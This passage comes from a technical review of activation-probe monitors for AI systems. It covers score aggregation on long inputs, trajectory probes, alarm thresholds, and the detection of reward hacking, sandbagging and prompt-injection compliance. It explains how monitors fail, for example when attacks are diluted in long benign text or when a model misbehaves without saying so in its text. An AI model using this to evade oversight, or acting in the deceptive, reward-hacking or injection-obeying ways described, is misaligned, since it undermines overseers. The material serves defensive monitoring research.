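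If auditors find no sign of deception or suspicion, that result covers only the transcripts they examined, and often only a sample of the tokens in them. Their tools can also miss what they are looking for. A customer's scaffold changes the model's inputs and may make the tools less accurate, so auditors can't assume the result holds for the customer's transcripts. The rates an audit reports don't apply there either, because they depend on the mix of transcripts.

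Customers can use an audit's explanations as hypotheses to test. The customer-service company could make its order-lookup tool return an obviously wrong delivery date and see whether the assistant reports the conflict. It could also edit its own tool descriptions one at a time and rerun the task. Karvonen and colleagues used this method, which requires no access to activations, to trace the "xqc" request to an unrelated default value. An audit before release couldn't find such a problem in the company's scaffold, because the company writes its tool descriptions after release.

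## Probes used as monitors when context, tools and environments change

Unlike an auditor, who can spend days on one transcript, a monitor has to judge every conversation while it is still going on. Probes suit monitoring because they read activations the model has already computed, so running one takes very little extra compute. But a probe scores every token, and these scores must be combined into a single decision about whether to flag the conversation. The rule for combining them can fail on longer inputs even if the probe still scores each token correctly.

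### From token scores to one decision

Let sⱼ be the probe's score at token j of an input with n tokens. A monitor could use only the last token's score, or it could take the average:

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

EleutherAI's *attention probes* learn which tokens should count most. At each token, the probe computes a second number, aⱼ, and uses it to weight the average:

attention = Σ exp(aⱼ) sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ)

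Instead of averaging scores over the whole input, a monitor can take the highest score at any token, or the highest average within a rolling window of, say, ten tokens. It can also update a moving average at each token, mⱼ = 0.5sⱼ + 0.5mⱼ₋₁, where sⱼ is the score at token j, and take the highest value this average reaches.

A recurrent probe has a small memory vector m, which it updates at every token:

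mⱼ = (1 − gⱼ) mⱼ₋₁ + gⱼ cⱼ

Here cⱼ is new information from the current token's activation, and gⱼ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory cⱼ replaces. The score is a linear function of mⱼ. Training determines both g and c, so the probe can learn to keep a sign of harm for thousands of tokens or to discard it when the conversation moves on.

Suppose a harmful request is 50 tokens long and each of its tokens scores +3, every harmless token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. For the attention rule, let a be 5 at harmful tokens and 0 elsewhere, so each harmful token gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one.

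| Rule | Request alone | With 950 harmless tokens | With 99,950 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3.00 | 2.55 | −0.72 |
| Maximum, or rolling window of ten | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The mean falls below the threshold once there are more than three harmless tokens for every harmful one. The attention rule's score stays above it until about 22,000 harmless tokens together outweigh the request. In the last column, the mean is −0.998, while an entirely harmless input would score −1. Ordinary variation between inputs would hide such a small difference, so a lower threshold wouldn't help much.

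The maximum has the opposite problem, because a false alarm becomes more likely as the input gets longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, and errors are independent across tokens, a 1,000-token input raises a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token input about 59% of the time. A rolling window gives some protection. If a window contains one stray token at +3 and nine at −1, its plain average is −0.6, which raises no alarm, whereas the moving average would jump from −1 to +1 and raise one. The next section covers how to set thresholds for long runs.

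### The Gemini probes on long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these rules in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has used the findings in the probes that monitor its public Gemini models.

The researchers trained all but one of the probes in the table without long inputs, and also chose the thresholds without them. They built the long tests by surrounding requests with code from GitHub repositories. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Harmful requests appeared at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

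| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum used after training | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Probe trained with the maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within a rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
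| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The first two rows are the most informative about the cause. Kramár and colleagues trained both linear probes in the same way and changed only the rule for combining scores, which reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%. The direction the probe learned from short inputs must therefore still have responded to harmful tokens in the middle of a million tokens of code. Most of the failure came from averaging the scores, rather than from the possibility raised in the first section, that the readout moves in long contexts and the probe needs refitting.

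The moving average isn't a usable fix, though, because it flagged 13.55% of the long harmless inputs and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The second percentage seems to come from only 61 conversations.

The attention probe may have failed partly because its threshold was too high for long inputs. It missed 87.88% of long attacks but raised no false alarms on long inputs, as would happen if all its scores shifted down by a similar amount. Kramár and colleagues report error rates at one threshold and not AUROC, so we can't tell how many attacks a lower threshold would have caught. They also write that the attention probe flags too much on long contexts, but in their results it flags far too little.

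Training the attention probe on long inputs reduced its miss rate to 1.34%, but training took 22 times the resources. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

The rolling-window probe did almost as well as the probe trained on long inputs, without training on any itself. It uses ten sets of attention weights and applies them within windows of ten tokens. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless inputs. These percentages are consistent with about 230 long attacks and 812 long harmless inputs, so the rolling-window probe missed roughly seven attacks and the probe trained on long inputs missed roughly three, too few to say which is better. The rolling-window probe's improvement over the ordinary attention probe is much more certain. When the researchers resampled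 their 100 training runs, it had the lower overall error more than 99% of the time.

Better aggregation causes some false alarms. On 812 long inputs, the ordinary attention probe raised none and the rolling window raised about ten. A company can trade false alarms against missed attacks by changing the threshold. In an earlier analysis that gave missed attacks less weight, the same design flagged only 0.37% of long harmless inputs but missed 9.96% of long attacks. False alarms are harder to control with the maximum. The version in the table flagged 7.76% of long harmless inputs, and a version with 20 heads instead of ten flagged 82.14%.

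Long inputs can also defeat monitors that read text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor, using the probe to decide clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash to read uncertain ones. Sending 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower estimated error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty was wide. This arrangement depends on the probe's errors falling among the uncertain cases. A mean probe that scores a diluted attack at −0.998 would treat it as a clear case and not send it to Flash.

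Even with the aggregation fixed, the rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of attacks that began as harmless conversations and escalated over several turns, about three times its miss rate on short attacks. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks. All of these tests also concern what users send to the model, so even a long request surrounded by source code contains none of the model's own tool calls or their results.

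### A probe trained on agent trajectories

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe trained on complete agent runs. Reflection AI built it for Beam, its model with 501 billion parameters. The probe is recurrent, has about 350,000 parameters and reads one layer. Its training set had 52,387 conversations with a median length of 18,600 tokens. More than half came from deployment. Most of the rest came from a synthetic campaign in which software played the user, and two vendors supplied the remainder.

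Alfano and colleagues split every conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk as harmful or harmless. They set two thresholds, at which the probe flagged at most 1% and 5% of harmless trajectories in a validation set. With the 5% limit, the probe detected 94.1% of harmful test trajectories and flagged 5.44% of harmless ones (standard errors of 0.6 and 0.52 percentage points). With the 1% limit, it detected 80.2% and flagged 0.98%.

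They compared probes trained on chunk labels with otherwise identical probes trained on a single label per trajectory. They measured performance with partial AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates below 10% and is rescaled so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one of three matched pairs, the chunk-label probe scored 0.900 at picking out harmful requests, against 0.641 for the trajectory-label probe. The trajectory-label probe was slightly better at picking out harmful trajectories (0.958 against 0.947). Trajectory labels may therefore be enough for a company that only wants a list of conversations to review the next day, but a probe used to stop an agent before a harmful tool call has to find the right step.

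Even the final probe often detected harmful behavior late. At the 5% setting, its first alert came before the first harmful chunk in 279 of 2,828 harmful trajectories, within that chunk in 1,586 and after it in 795. The remaining 168 had no alert. An agent may already have acted by the time a late alert arrives.

The recurrent memory also helped more with locating harm than with detecting it. On chunks, the recurrent probe reached a partial AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.835 for a probe with no memory, which scored each token separately and took the maximum. On whole trajectories, the recurrent probe scored 0.950 (standard error 0.005) and the probe with no memory scored 0.939 (standard error 0.006).

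### Which changes the probe survived

Alfano and colleagues tested several changes directly by training one probe on data similar to the test set and another on different data. In the synthetic campaign, some tools ran in isolated software environments, while a language model generated the results of others. The table gives partial AUROC on chunks.

| Test trajectories | Training data without such trajectories | Score with such trajectories in training | Score without them | Difference (95% interval) |
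|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tools | Simulated tools | 0.903 | 0.892 | −0.012 (−0.025 to 0.001) |
| Transcripts written by Beam | Transcripts written by DeepSeek V4.1 | 0.926 | 0.897 | −0.029 (−0.040 to −0.018) |
| Deployment and vendor data | Synthetic campaign only | 0.836 | 0.698 | −0.138 (−0.148 to −0.127) |

Moving from simulated to real tools had little effect, and the interval includes zero, so there may have been no loss. Moving from real to simulated tools made a difference of less than 0.001. This helps developers because simulated tools are much cheaper to set up. But both kinds of trajectory came from the same campaign, with similar goals and the same labelling method, so the comparison isolates the change in tools. When a company connects its assistant to a real browser, the users' requests and the instructions usually change too.

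The loss from training on DeepSeek's transcripts is small but clearer. Every probe in this comparison read Beam's activations, since the researchers ran DeepSeek's transcripts through Beam too. The loss therefore comes from the text, perhaps because the two models differ in wording and habits. (Moving a probe to a different model is a separate problem, covered later.) The reverse test showed no loss. A probe trained on Beam's transcripts scored 0.926 on DeepSeek's, slightly higher than the 0.919 of a probe trained on DeepSeek's own.

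The last row shows a far larger effect. A probe trained only on the campaign scored 0.937 on new campaign trajectories and 0.698 on deployment and vendor ones. Replacing part of the training data with deployment and vendor trajectories, while keeping the number of chunks about the same, raised the second score to 0.836 and lowered the first by only 0.007. The broader data closed a little over half of the original gap between the two scores. The rest may reflect harder cases or less consistent labels, and the experiment can't distinguish between these.

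Changing the users and tasks mattered much more than switching between real and simulated tools. A company that tests its probe on a convincing simulation of its new tools, but with the same scripted customers, could easily conclude that the probe is safe to use when it isn't.

### One threshold on different traffic

The final probe was trained on data from every source, but its performance still varied between them. These are the results at the two fixed settings, with one standard error.

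| Source of test trajectories | Harmful detected, 1% setting | Harmless flagged, 1% setting | Harmful detected, 5% setting | Harmless flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 92.1% ± 1.4 | 0.21% ± 0.15 | 97.8% ± 0.6 | 2.48% ± 0.70 |
| Deployment | 72.7% ± 1.3 | 1.32% ± 0.27 | 92.5% ± 0.7 | 6.93% ± 0.60 |
| Gray Swan (vendor) | 77.0% ± 6.0 | 1.75% ± 1.96 | 89.8% ± 3.6 | 19.30% ± 8.57 |
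| Handshake (vendor) | 93.2% ± 1.6 | 3.61% ± 1.42 | 98.1% ± 0.8 | 9.64% ± 2.25 |

At the 1% setting, the probe detected 92.1% of harmful trajectories in the campaign and 72.7% in deployment. The standard errors are much too small to explain this gap of 19 percentage points. A shortage of training examples can't explain it either, since deployment supplied more conversations than any other source. A separate threshold for deployment wouldn't close the gap, because the probe also raised false alarms more often there than in the campaign, and lowering the threshold to catch more harmful trajectories would add to them.

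The 19.3% rate for Gray Swan is high but very uncertain, because it comes from 11 of 57 harmless trajectories, some of them related to one another. The range within two standard errors is about 2% to 36%, so the true rate could be below the intended 5% or several times that.

The probe can also raise fewer false alarms than intended. At the 5% setting, it flagged 0.56% (standard error 0.13) of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some over a million tokens long, between real users and other coding agents. With the same threshold, its estimated false-alarm rate ranged from 0.56% to 19.3%, depending on where the trajectories came from.

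This follows from how the researchers chose the threshold, which limits false alarms across the validation set as a whole, so a source with few trajectories there has little influence on it. If the customer-service company sets a threshold on a mixture of 90% order enquiries and 10% complaints, the overall false-alarm rate can look acceptable while complaints trigger most of the false alarms. If a new tool then raises the share of complaints, the overall rate will rise even if the probe's scores on each type of conversation stay the same. Reporting the rate separately for each type would reveal the difference between them.

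A low false-alarm rate on coding sessions doesn't show that the probe would catch an attack hidden in one, because all the sessions were harmless. Longer trajectories may also be harder to monitor. Detection in the campaign declined as the preceding text grew longer, but only 29 trajectories had more than 128,000 tokens before a labelled chunk, and the content changed along with the length.

### When the text gives the behaviour away

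A scaffold can also remove the evidence that a probe relies on. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examined probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Many test sets for such behaviours contain explicit textual evidence of them, such as a system prompt instructing the model to underperform or a mention of the plan in the model's reasoning. Filtering out this evidence lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the setting.

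The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever stating it. On these models, AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. AUROC for sandbagging was 0.51, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.89. Some of this drop could come from the retraining rather than the missing text, but the filtering results also suggest that missing text lowers AUROC.

Suppose the customer-service assistant writes in its reasoning that it will tell a customer the refund has gone through when it hasn't. A deception probe may score those words very highly and the polite reply that follows much lower. A scaffold could turn reasoning off, so the model never writes those words. It could delete old reasoning to save space, so activations at later tokens no longer draw on it. Or it could keep the reasoning in the model's context but send the monitor only the activations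 from the final reply. Attention may then have carried some of the information into the reply, but a probe that learned to respond to the explicit statement may not detect it there.

No one has measured how large this effect would be for Reflection AI's probe. A single chunk in its data can contain both a harmful tool call and the reasoning that led to it, and an alert anywhere in the chunk counts as correct. This scoring makes sense for a monitor that can see the reasoning, because an earlier alert is more useful. But the reported detection rates don't measure how often the probe would flag the tool call alone.

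Individual words can make a probe's test results misleading. *The Illusion of Intent* studied probes that detect malicious intent and often perform almost perfectly across datasets. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes now usually ranked benign inputs as more malicious than malicious ones, which a new threshold couldn't fix.

A probe that relies on text can still be useful if incriminating words always appear before a harmful action, because it can detect them with little compute. But a language model reading the transcript could detect them too, and the probe would offer no protection when the text looks innocent, which is when people most want access to activations. The company could find out which kind of probe it has by taking conversations with known outcomes and scoring the assistant's replies twice, once with the reasoning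 in the context and once without it. If the scores separate honest from deceptive replies only when the reasoning is included, the probe depends on the reasoning, and any scaffold change that affects the reasoning calls for a new test.

### A frozen probe that kept its advantage

Some probes do detect more than words. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of eight pairs, each assigning an action word to a noun, followed by irrelevant text and a question about one of the nouns. Models often gave the wrong action, but a linear probe at the last token of the question could sometimes recover the right one. On questions the models got wrong, the probe's accuracy was 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight actions (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6 points).

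A search for particular words can't explain this result. When the researchers kept the list the same and changed only which noun they asked about, the probe's output tended to change accordingly.

They used the probe to detect errors by comparing its answer with the model's:

score = probe's confidence, if the two answers agree

score = −(probe's confidence), if they disagree

A low score suggests that the model is wrong. Across 16 models, the score detected errors with an AUROC 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence did (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126). The score must compare the probe with the model's answer, because the probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's. The entropy of the model's output probabilities, a simpler measure that needs no probe, did nearly as well, and the difference could be due to chance.

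Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes for six models and tested them on inputs with new nouns and actions, new irrelevant prose, or a different amount of irrelevant text. Under each change, the probe kept its advantage over the model's confidence in all six models. The advantage averaged 0.100 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136), only slightly below the average of 0.120 on the original inputs. When the researchers combined two changes, the probe kept its advantage in five of the six models. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which had the smallest original advantage (0.018), the probe did worse than the model's confidence by 0.081 in one combination and 0.149 in the other.

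This is evidence that a probe can keep working on new text without refitting. But the result measures the probe's advantage over the model's confidence, which may also have become less reliable on the new inputs, so the probe could have got worse and still stayed ahead. A good AUROC also doesn't show that a fixed alarm threshold would still work on those inputs. The vocabulary result is the hardest to interpret, because it is unclear how a probe fitted to choose among known action words handles new ones.

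The task also kept fixed much of what a scaffold usually changes. The probe always read the last token of a short question, the answer was always one word, and there were no tools or earlier replies. The probe didn't have to find a few important tokens in a long input, so the dilution that made the mean probe fail on Gemini couldn't occur.

Ravulapalli and colleagues did find one change that removed most of the signal. When a later instruction replaced the action assigned to a noun, the probe's accuracy on the model's errors fell almost to chance. Agents often face this situation, such as when a file that was unlocked at step 3 is locked at step 9, or a customer changes the delivery address mid-conversation.

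## Alarm thresholds when an agent runs longer or retries

A scaffold change can make a monitor worse even if its individual scores stay just as accurate. Suppose the customer-service company sets its probe's threshold so that 5% of harmless steps raise an alarm. Engineers then revise the scaffold to make the assistant check its progress more often and retry failed tool calls, which lengthens a typical conversation from 10 steps to 20. The probe now has twice as many chances to raise a false alarm in a typical conversation.

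### How false alarms add up

Let p be the chance that a harmless step raises an alarm and n the number of steps. Each step stays quiet with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, all n stay quiet with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Steps in one conversation share most of their text, so they usually aren't independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the limits for that case:

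p ≤ P(at least one false alarm) ≤ min(1, np)

The lower limit applies when every conversation that raises an alarm raises one at every step. The upper limit applies when the alarms are spread across as many conversations as possible. The table shows the results for p = 5%.

| Harmless steps | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5% | 25% |
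| 10 | 40.1% | 5% | 50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5% | 100% |

The range is so wide that a per-step rate is a poor guide to how many conversations will raise an alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured this for a probe on Qwen3-32B. One agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret, and the probe predicted before each model call whether that call would leak it. Episodes without a leak had a median of 23 scored calls. At a 5% alarm rate per call, 69% of these episodes would raise an alarm if alarms were independent, but 59% did. Raghav attributes the gap to alarms clustering in the same episodes, though differences in episode length could also contribute.

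How much this matters depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm sends one step to a reviewer, the company can expect np reviews per conversation, so doubling the steps doubles the work. If an alarm stops the assistant, the threshold in Raghav's experiment would have halted most harmless episodes.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer real leaks. If false alarms are independent across steps, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% per conversation requires a per-step rate of 0.51% for 10 steps and 0.26% for 20. When Raghav raised the threshold until about one harmless episode in twenty set off an alarm, the share of leaking calls caught fell from 82% to 21%. Requiring a second, text-based detector to agree before halting the agent didn't help. The best such pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10.

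Retries also make it more likely that a harmful action will get past the monitor. If a probe catches 90% of harmful attempts and the scaffold allows three, the chance that at least one goes unflagged is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, assuming independence.

### Thresholds for whole runs

A company can avoid the arithmetic by setting the threshold on complete runs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a false alarm whenever a safe sequence raises any alarm, then choose one threshold that limits how often this happens. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, similarly record the highest score in each successful run. A run raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so dependence between steps doesn't matter. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that, in a monitor for industrial-maintenance agents, thresholds set on complete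 runs met a 5% target that thresholds set on separate time windows missed.

These methods allow runs to vary in length, but they assume that future runs come from the same population as the calibration runs. A scaffold that makes every run longer breaks that assumption. If 5% of the old runs raised an alarm and each new run consists of three independent attempts, each as long as an old run, 14.3% of the new runs will raise at least one alarm.

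Sadhuka and colleagues also use an alarm rule that should, in theory, limit false alarms however long the run. At each step, they divide the probability of the scores so far in a failed run by their probability in a successful one. If those probabilities are exact, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 in a successful run. In practice, they have to estimate the probabilities, and a variant of the rule exceeded its target false-alarm rate on two of three datasets. A new scaffold could also change the probabilities, so the rule still requires new data.

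### Why 59 harmless runs are the minimum

Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of harmless conversations will raise an alarm. The most cautious threshold it can take from its data is the highest score among m harmless conversations. That threshold is too low only if all m happened to miss the top 5% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. The company therefore needs

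0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

so it needs 59 conversations. The same calculation gives 29 for a 10% budget and 299 for a 1% budget. Sadhuka and colleagues give the same formula.

The conversations must be independent, so 59 steps of one conversation or ten retries each of six tasks don't qualify. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the threshold will catch anything. With more data, the company can use a lower threshold and still meet the budget. With 100 harmless conversations, it can set the threshold at the second-highest score for a 5% budget and the fifth-highest for 10%.

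One of Gao's tests had too few independent tasks to set an alarm threshold. It used ST-WebAgentBench, which gives web agents tasks in a customer-management program, and the probe predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.87. The test set contained 2,237 scored actions, but many came from variants of the same task, and the calibration set had only 23 independent harmless task templates. No threshold could meet a 5% or 10% false-alarm budget with the required confidence, so Gao's procedure set none. A monitor with no threshold never raises an alarm, so reporting its false-alarm rate as 0% would be misleading.

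### A good AUROC and no detections

Gao's other agent test ran Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an instruction in a tool result. After the agent had read the planted instruction, the monitor used the model's next input to predict whether the rest of the run would carry the instruction out. Gao planned ten attempts at each case and treated them as one unit, as if a scaffold had retried the task. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one attempt that resisted the attack, and as a detection if it flagged at least one that obeyed the instruction. A case with both kinds of attempt counts towards both rates.

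Gao fixed the thresholds on 100 harmless calibration units before looking at the test results.

| Monitor | False alarms, 5% setting | Detected, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detected, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, tool information and a larger model's forecasts | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
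| Both of the above combined | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations averaged over the input | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The probe in the last row detected nothing at the 5% setting despite an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless attempts, while the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless cases. The AUROC was also computed on single attempts, whereas the threshold applies to the highest score among up to ten. This probe raised no false alarms at either setting, so a lower threshold might have caught more, but the calibration data provided no basis for choosing one.

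The other monitors had the opposite problem at the 10% setting, with false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Even at this setting, a threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 scores should flag only about 5% of new harmless cases. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same population, the last-token probe would flag 14 or more of the 75 harmless test cases only 0.17% of the time. The two sets used the same scaffold and model and differed only in the users' tasks, so a change of tasks alone can invalidate a threshold.

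Gao also recalculated the results for fewer attempts, setting a new threshold each time. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor detected 36% of harmful cases with one attempt, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. When Gao tested each of the ten attempts as a separate single-attempt policy, only four had enough calibration data for a 5% threshold. Their detection rates ranged from 5% to 36%, so the apparent decline started from the highest of the four. At the 10% setting, detection did not decline steadily. The arithmetic for retries is sound, but this experiment is too small to measure how retries affect detection.

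### Three questions about a threshold

Gao separates three questions that can't be answered from a single AUROC: whether there is enough data to set a threshold, whether that threshold separates harmful cases from harmless ones, and whether its error rates carry over to deployment. ST-WebAgentBench has too little data to set a threshold. AgentDojo has enough, but its thresholds barely separate harmful cases from harmless ones at the 5% setting, and the false-alarm rate doesn't carry over at the 10% setting.

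Results were better in two simpler tests, one on identifying high-stakes inputs and the other on predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request. Monitors that combined activations with text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At the 5% setting, they caught 64% and 72% of cases while staying within the false-alarm budget. Text-based monitors caught 38% and 61%. Activations helped, but both combined monitors fell short of the 80% detection rate that Gao required.

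More training data or a better AUROC won't necessarily solve these problems. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% setting did worse than the original monitor, so the method isn't reliable.

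A threshold can also fail to carry over for reasons unrelated to activations. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail based on text similarity, with a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies. If new replies had been independent draws from the same population, this result would have limited the false-alarm rate to about 1.5% with 95% confidence. On new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of another's. Scaffold revisions often change formats in this way.

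Gao uses the three questions to limit what a result can support. The weakest claim is that a probe can read some property from the activations. A stronger claim is that activations improve on the predictions of a good monitor given only the text available at the same moment. The strongest is that a threshold fixed in advance stays within its false-alarm budget and catches enough harmful cases. The two agent tests support only the weakest claim, while the tests on high-stakes inputs and refusals support the second. None supports the strongest, partly because Gao had seen earlier results on the two simpler benchmarks and hadn't fixed a minimum test size for them in advance.

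The audit is too narrow to show that activation monitors generally fail as alarms. Both agent tests used activations from one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. AgentDojo supplied 38 harmful cases, two fewer than Gao's minimum, so even zero detections are compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9%. The test included only one kind of attack. Gao chose the ten-attempt unit as a stress test, so its error rates don't apply to an agent that tries once or to a scaffold that stops at the first alarm. All detections and false alarms at the 5% setting came from AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which resembles the variation between sources in Reflection AI's data.

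### Reading the activations in context

So far, the monitor has used the same threshold at every step, but the same activation may be more worrying when the agent can act on it. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested this for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing the intended task.

They placed agents in a text-based household simulation and added actions such as "choose easy grader" and "claim task complete". They also fine-tuned versions of each model on harmless data, reward-hacking data or a mixture. At every step, a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features gave each reasoning token a reward-hacking score. The researchers combined summaries of this score with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, and with information about the agent's situation:

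P(next action is risky) = σ(w·z + v·c + b)

Here z contains the internal signals and c the context, including the step number, the type of the previous action, the reasoning budget, the environment and whether an exploit is available. The weights w and v and the offset b come from logistic regression.

The table gives the results for Qwen. Average precision summarises the share of flagged steps that are risky across thresholds. A random ranking's average precision equals the share of risky steps in the data, so the table shows the gain over that share.

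| Next action | Information used | AUROC | Gain in average precision | Caught by flagging the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad action | Reward-hacking score | 0.565 | 0.020 | 19.7% |
| Any bad action | Uncertainty | 0.601 | 0.102 | 25.7% |
| Any bad action | All internal signals and context | 0.667 | 0.164 | 30.6% |
| Explicit exploit | Reward-hacking score | 0.769 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Explicit exploit | Score and uncertainty | 0.744 | 0.131 | 61.4% |
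| Explicit exploit | All internal signals and context | 0.756 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

The reward-hacking score was nearly useless for detecting bad actions in general. Flagging 20% of steps caught about 20% of them, as random flagging would. Adding uncertainty and context helped considerably, but this category includes invalid moves and other ordinary mistakes, which the score wasn't designed to detect. For explicit exploits, which are closer to what a safety monitor needs to catch, adding context made the monitor slightly worse. The gain in average precision fell from 0.131 with all the internal signals to 0.111 with context included, and the score alone did best on the other two measures.

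The fine-tuned versions give better evidence that context matters. The version trained only on reward-hacking data had the highest average activation score, 0.966, but chose the easy grader on 1% of steps. The version trained on an equal mixture averaged 0.894 and chose it on 22.5%. A company that ranked these two by activation score would wrongly conclude that the first chose the easy grader more often.

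The results were less consistent for Llama and Falcon. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Wilhelm and Kao tested only the score and uncertainty together, so that test can't show what context adds. They measured how well the monitor ranks steps but didn't set a threshold for whole episodes, so false alarms could accumulate with this monitor too.

### Would context calibration need refitting?

The monitor's regression probably needs refitting when the scaffold changes, because several of its context inputs describe the scaffold. If engineers add a tool, the regression has no fitted weight for whether the previous action used that tool. A longer step limit can also change the meaning of an existing input. Suppose the monitor represents progress as the step number divided by the limit and gives it a weight of 2. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 changes the value at step 9 from 0.9 to 0.3. An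 estimated risk of 50% would fall to 23%, even with identical activations.

Wilhelm and Kao didn't test their monitor under a changed scaffold. The closest evidence comes from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which trained a predictor of agent success using step counts, tool use, errors and the text of the run, but not activations. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the researchers withheld either the agent's model or its scaffold from training. When the predictor was at least 85% confident of success, it was right 81.8% of the time for unseen models and 69.0% for unseen scaffolds. Its predictions of failure remained accurate, at 88.0% for unseen models and 91.8% for unseen scaffolds. A scaffold change can therefore invalidate only part of a context-based monitor.

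Other evidence suggests that refitting isn't always necessary. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, applied a similar predictor to coding agents whose models weren't in its training data. Large, persistent errors in confidence appeared in only two combinations of model and predicted outcome. Cao changed the model rather than the scaffold, so the test shows only that errors after a change can be limited to particular cases.

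Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimated an agent's chance of success from its token probabilities over a whole run. An estimator trained on MMLU-Pro exam questions and moved to the much harder Humanity's Last Exam ranked runs about as well as one trained on the harder set, with an AUROC of 0.645. But its average calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031, probably because the agent succeeded far less often on the harder questions. Adjusting the offset b might correct much of such an error without changing the other weights. An estimator trained on seven datasets was also better calibrated on GAIA than one trained on GAIA itself, so training across many scaffolds might reduce how often a context-based monitor needs refitting.

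## Rechecking findings after a scaffold change

A company can usually test whether a scaffold change has broken a finding by running the old and new scaffolds on the same model. For example, a coding agent might have a misuse probe and a steering vector. The probe flags requests for help with cyberattacks, with its threshold set so that it also flags 1% of harmless tasks. The vector makes the agent less likely to run shell commands when the user has only asked a question. Over a few months, the company adds web search, then a memory file, then automatic retries.

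### What model updates show about stale monitors

Much of the evidence on rechecking probes comes from changes to the model, which Gao treats as a separate problem. Duan (2026) froze probes trained on two open models and tested them after 12 kinds of model update in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Storing the weights at lower precision cut a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information failed most often. Refitted probes recovered a median 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information had survived.

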